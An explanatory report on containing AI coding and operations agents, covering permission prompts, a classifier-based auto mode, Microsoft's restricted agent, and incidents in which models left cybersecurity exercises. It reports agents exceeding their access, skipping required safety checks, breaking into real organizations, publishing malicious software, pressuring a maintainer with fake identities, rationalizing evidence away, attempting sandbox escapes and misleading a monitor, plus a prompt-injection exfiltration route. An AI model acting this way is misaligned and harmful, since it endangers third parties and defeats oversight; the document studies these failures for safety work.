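Claude Code originally asked for permission before it changed a file, ran most commands or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. These approval rates don't show how many of the approved commands were dangerous. A careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was harmless.

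An experiment gives better evidence that people stop checking permission prompts. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer.

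Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. This is good evidence that the agent could work longer without interruption, but it doesn't measure harm. A prompt may disappear because the sandbox has made the command safe, or only because the software no longer requires approval for it. The sandbox allows a command that deletes a day's uncommitted work from the project folder, for example, because the agent has to be able to change files there.

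Fewer prompts might still make people more careful with those that remain. An 84% cut would reduce a session of 50 prompts to 8, which would keep the user in the early part, when the testers did best. But even then they missed about five in six dangerous commands.

The case for a hard limit is stronger when nothing about a request looks wrong. In February 2026, a researcher testing Anthropic's defenses tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked routine but included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would reliably stop this, because the instructions came from the user. It doesn't report repeating the exercise with those limits in place.

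### Letting a classifier approve actions

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a language model that decides whether each action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A quick first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower second check reviews them. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

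*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent paper, tested auto mode on cleanup and maintenance tasks where the user's request left the scope or risk unclear. The table combines its results with Anthropic's.

| Test | Number of actions | Error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday use by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| Real cases where Claude exceeded its instructions | 52 | Allowed a dangerous action | 17% |
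| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Allowed a dangerous action | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | Allowed a dangerous action | 11% |
| Ambiguous tasks, independent test | 111 | Blocked a harmless action | 19.8% |
| Ambiguous tasks, independent test | 142 | Allowed a dangerous action | 81% |

The 17% figure comes from about nine mistakes in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's history.

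The 81% figure comes from tasks chosen to be difficult, so it doesn't estimate the error rate in everyday use. It is also high partly because auto mode doesn't check edits to files inside the project. Anthropic leaves these edits unchecked because developers can review them through version control.

The classifier did much better than people on the testers' commands. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 that it allowed, so adding a tester's review to auto mode would have caught only 6 of its 116 misses.

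Anthropic also looked for harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These figures measure harm more directly than a count of prompts does, but they are weaker evidence than a randomized trial. Users of the two modes may have been doing different work, and a language model graded the harm. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of a sandbox. Anthropic recommends auto mode as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

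### What Microsoft's cloud agent lost

The Azure SRE Agent investigates faults in cloud systems and can make repairs. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), the Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe four mistakes that led them to redesign it:

- When its access token expired, the agent got a researcher to complete a new login and saved the resulting tokens for reuse.
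- It had no tool for reading images, so it sent a test screenshot to a public text-recognition website.
- It found a customer's secret credential, quoted it in a report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it.
- It was supposed to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the situation resembled an earlier one.

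None of these cases involved an attacker. The screenshot case shows that an agent can replace a missing tool with something worse. In the last case, the agent needed a fallback for when it couldn't complete its checks.

Microsoft responded by moving the controls out of the agent's reach and restricting what its environment allowed.

| What the agent lost | How it can still work |
|---|---|
| Access to the software that controls it | It has full control inside its own virtual machine, where it can run programs and install packages |
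| Open internet access | It can connect to approved destinations |
| Possession of login credentials | Its tools receive a temporary stand-in, which a proxy exchanges for a real credential |
| Freedom to change live systems | It can read without approval, but a person must approve each change, and deletions are blocked |

Each stand-in works once, for one operation at one destination. If the agent uploads code to a particular repository, the proxy supplies the credential for that upload only. The delivery robot's equivalent would be a guard who unlocks one office for one delivery, in place of the master key card in the robot's frame.

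Having a person approve every change is safe but slow, so Microsoft is building a separate guard to decide which changes can go ahead without approval, based on the operation, the target and the evidence. The guard might let an agent restart a test machine that has stopped responding, but it would not let the agent shut down an important server with two checks missing.

Microsoft's account explains how an agent can do useful work without holding credentials. It gives no figures for completed tasks, failed tasks or harm prevented, so readers can't tell how much work the restrictions stop the agent from doing. Customers may also have to enable some protection themselves. Microsoft's engineers describe a system that blocks outside connections by default, but the company's product documentation lists "unrestricted" as the default network mode.

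### Tasks that fail for want of access

A sandbox can block harmless tasks as well as harmful ones. According to Anthropic's documentation, Docker, a common program for packaging and running software, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Most database connections fail even when the user has approved the destination, because the database software doesn't use the sandbox's proxy. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", since developers have to configure each new capability.

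In the first version of Claude Cowork, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the agent couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the agent's main program out of the virtual machine, but the agent still executes code inside it. Isolation also caused a problem for companies, because their security software could no longer monitor activity in the virtual machine. They can export event logs afterwards, but these don't replace live monitoring.

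In the earlier condition for leaving out an option, *pH* > *qC*, *q* is high for coding because projects often need another program or website. Claude Code keeps *C* low by letting Claude request access or ask to run a failed command outside the sandbox. A person or the classifier decides, depending on the settings. But a person who approves almost every prompt will probably approve most of these requests too, which can weaken the sandbox. Administrators can turn off the option to run failed commands outside the sandbox, but more tasks will then fail.

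Users have a strong incentive to loosen controls in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve some shell commands automatically, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. These figures concern permission prompts, not the sandbox, but a sandbox that often blocks users' work gives them the same incentive to loosen it.

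### Approved connections and blocked ones

An approved destination may allow more than the designer intended. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers to work, so its network limits allowed that connection. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude use the connection to upload a user's files to someone else's Anthropic account. Anthropic now also checks that each request belongs to the user's own session. Anthropic concluded that approving a destination means approving every function available there.

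A sandbox also needs the right settings. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported a review of recent internal tests of unreleased models. In the tests that used its sandbox tools, the company found that no model had broken through the boundary. It also found that models had exploited several incorrect settings, though none of these incidents compromised systems outside the sandbox.

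Blocking one route also doesn't ensure that an agent will stop. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions by Anthropic's models, some of which involved working around a restriction. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the incidents in its 2026 cybersecurity evaluations.

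Developers often want an agent to look for another route when one fails. If a package website is down, the agent should try an approved alternative, but if someone has blocked the website to keep data from leaving, it should stop or ask. The agent can't distinguish these situations from an error that reports only a failed connection. When auto mode blocks an action, it therefore gives Claude a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. The model may still ignore that instruction, so the sandbox has to enforce its restrictions regardless.

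## Claude models told they had no internet access

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that several Claude models had reached the internet from cybersecurity exercises that should have been sealed off, and had broken into real organizations' systems. Anthropic's prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Their picture of their situation therefore left out their internet access, much as the delivery robot's world model left out the key card in its frame.

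A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the internet connection open without either company knowing. The models were therefore misinformed by accident, not to make them safer. Holtman's planner uses a deliberately false model and never revises the false part, but a Claude model could have rejected the false sentence in its prompt once it had seen enough evidence against it.

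### Four exercises that reached real systems

Each exercise was a capture-the-flag challenge that required the model to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The prompts did not identify which systems were part of the exercise or limit where the model could look. To measure what the models could do, they were run without the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

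Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents on July 30, after the company reviewed 141,006 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth that the first review had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

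| Model | What led it outside the exercise | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company | Downloaded user data and, in one run, deleted a user's account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan relied on a public software registry | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
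| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into another organization's system and downloaded files |

Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new software in isolation to check it. The registry removed the package within an hour.

Two of the models had lost their target and had no working way to end the task. The Opus 4.6 version tried to abort eight times, but a setup error kept the abort command from working. The internal research model had no such command. When Anthropic replayed its run with permission to end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone. In replays from a later point, when its reasoning had already turned to whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. A working exit would probably have prevented the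 third-party break-in if the model had used it early.

### Two explanations from Anthropic

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how reliably they act as their makers intend. The models had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence that something is wrong.

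By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and named two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence selectively to justify what the model is already doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed.

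A model can reasonably discount some evidence against its prompt. Suppose it trusts the prompt enough to put the odds of a simulation at 99 to 1, and each new sign is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One sign raises the chance that the internet is real from 1% to about 4%, and five independent signs raise it to about 91%. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, most of them on the real internet, so it had many chances to correct its view. But further signs don't raise the chance if the model supposes that it is in a perfect replica of the internet, because it would expect the same realistic details there. The internal research model concluded that it was in such a replica.

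Even a small chance of real victims should affect what a model does. In a replay, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it called the 5% a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2%, though it had received no new evidence.

### What fresh copies made of the evidence

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the original model had received, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In its chain of thought, the text a model writes while deciding what to do, the original had clearly recognized such signs in about 1% of cases. It had attributed them to the simulation in 72% and had not addressed whether the system was real in the other 27%.

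This shows that Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence, but it doesn't show that bias kept it from doing so during the run. The copies hadn't seen the prompt with the false description, and the researchers asked them directly whether each result looked real. Reasonable trust in the prompt could explain some of the difference.

The timing of the model's answers is harder to explain this way. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. The false description was there from the start and the evidence against it kept growing, so a model weighing the evidence fairly should have become more doubtful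 of the description. However, the answers depended on how the researchers phrased the question, and the rate rose again to about 30% after the software summarized the model's earlier work to save space.

Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers said its answer was a private note that its operators wouldn't read (27%, compared with 13% otherwise).

### Clearer evidence and the same behavior

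The two explanations predict different results if a model gets better evidence. If a false belief caused the attack, correcting that belief should stop the attack. Anthropic tested this by going back to chosen points in the transcript, editing what Mythos 5 had just seen, and letting it continue.

One of these points came just before the model committed to publishing the package. Adding realistic signs, such as genuine security certificates, raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. In one replay it wrote that it was looking at either the real registry or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

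Mythos 5 stopped publishing the package by its original route only when the researchers added a line saying that the machine was on the public internet and not a replica. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays. So its beliefs affected its actions, but it required far more proof that it might harm someone than a careful agent would. This result supports the September explanation more strongly than the fresh-copy test does, because the false description was present in every version the researchers compared.

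Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity with a tool that turns it into written descriptions. For 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. The tool can invent details, and Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. The company found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

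Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing real was at stake also misled a monitor that Anthropic uses to catch dangerous behavior in transcripts. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when the chain of thought was included, and about 50% when it was removed. Claude Code's auto mode, which doesn't show its classifier the agent's explanations, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have blocked only 7% of the internal research model's actions, perhaps because those actions looked like an ordinary exercise.

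### How the three models differed

Anthropic has not yet studied the Opus 4.6 version in the same depth. The other three models responded to different kinds of information.

| Model | Its stated view of the target | What stopped it in replays | What did not reliably stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | An explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet | Realistic signs, even when it acknowledged them |
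| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognized a real company | A statement in its own chain of thought that the target was real | Seeing the company's name |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A note from the operator forbidding access | A record showing that the target was a long-established business |

The internal research model recognized that its target was a real company and stopped the attack unprompted. In July, Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism about newer models. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point for up to ten actions, the model stopped only 5.5% of the time. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have about a 50% chance of stopping within 120 actions. If a model that continues once is likely to keep continuing, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is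 closer to the truth.

This model was more open about its bias than Mythos 5. When the researchers challenged its reasoning, it acknowledged at least some bias every time, and in 28% of answers it reversed its position and concluded that the internet was real.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In replays, it said 89% of the time that the target was a real company and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the company's system. It assumed the organizers had arranged this permission, because it could reach the site from the exercise and the names matched. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

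The replays fit this account. Opus 4.7 interacted with the real site in about 69% of unedited replays and 67% of replays that included the business record. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read the site without changing anything. The operator's note cut it to zero. The false statement that the model had no internet access explains little, because the model had already worked out that the site was real. The prompt also didn't say which systems were in scope, which probably mattered more.

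### Newer models in simulated versions

Anthropic then built exercises in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. An AI system simulated the environment and tried to draw out bad behavior. The company measured how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving someone or breaking into a third party's system. It also tested whether models would try to escape a sandbox during ordinary coding work.

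| Model | Severely harmful action in the cybersecurity exercise | Attempted to leave the sandbox in coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but not better than every older model. In the cybersecurity exercise, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in 21% and 22% of runs. Mythos 5 therefore looks more like an outlier than part of a steady improvement.

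Anthropic warns against taking these rates at face value. The simulated environment pushed models toward misbehavior, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce, and the company doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake. Messages supposedly from people were machine-written and sounded that way. A model that behaves badly after correctly identifying a simulation might behave well in reality, but the original incidents show that a model can also mistake a real situation for a simulation.

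Models may be quick to suspect a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, again correctly, that the environment was simulated. The prompt may therefore have reinforced a habit the model already had.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause, but it now calls it a mistake to have left some tasks it had built out of Mythos 5's training. In these tasks, a legitimate obstacle made success impossible, and the model earned reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version with the tasks and one without, and released the one without, partly because employees found it more usable. In a later experiment, a version with more training of this kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with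 4.1 for the released model.

### When the internet was open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July 2026, though it had not falsely told the models that they had no internet access. It had deliberately given them access so that they could download tools. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. There were 19 such actions, of which Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

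In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this attack for UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 had often claimed that the maintainer was a simulated character, sometimes for poor reasons. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants.

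The researchers replayed the attack in a simulation and edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four pieces added, the model said more often than not, when asked, that attacking was harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it attacked in every replay.

Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But this mismatch between their answers and actions was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, did not attack, possibly in part because it suspected an alignment test.

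So Mythos 5 attacked real people even when no one had told it anything false about the internet. It also behaved similarly in exercises that a different organization ran, which counts against part of the explanation in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That article blames the supply chain for evaluations because one company built all four of Anthropic's exercises.

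The false description may still have made the attacks more likely. Anthropic said in August that the description may have led the models to question whether the systems they saw were real. In some runs of the UK exercise, the prompt also contained an error, which led the model to think it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended scope. But the model misbehaved in runs with correct instructions too.

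The rates don't show how much the description contributed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) for UK AISI. Anthropic's own incidents involved seven runs, but the company hasn't said how many of the runs it reviewed had a working connection. A direct test would run the same exercise with and without the false statement about internet access. Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5 instead changed what the model saw later.

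Most of the evidence on Anthropic's four incidents also comes from Anthropic. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its analysis. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks from September, with access to transcripts and staff. UK AISI is also sharing its own transcripts with METR. METR has not yet reported its findings.

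### Stating a fact and giving an instruction

Anthropic now tells outside evaluators to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The claim presents the option as absent, so if the model finds a connection anyway, nothing in the prompt forbids using it. The instruction forbids internet use whether or not a connection exists.

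Instructions also don't reliably stop an attack. In replays of the registry attack, Anthropic added a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since reading it. In the UK replays, the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the model's summary, along with the 16 other additions, and Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 cases.

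Anthropic therefore also asks evaluators to verify before each evaluation that the sandbox is closed, and to run a monitor that can end the exercise if the model goes out of scope. They should confirm that the challenge can be solved, because a model that can't reach its target often starts looking for another.
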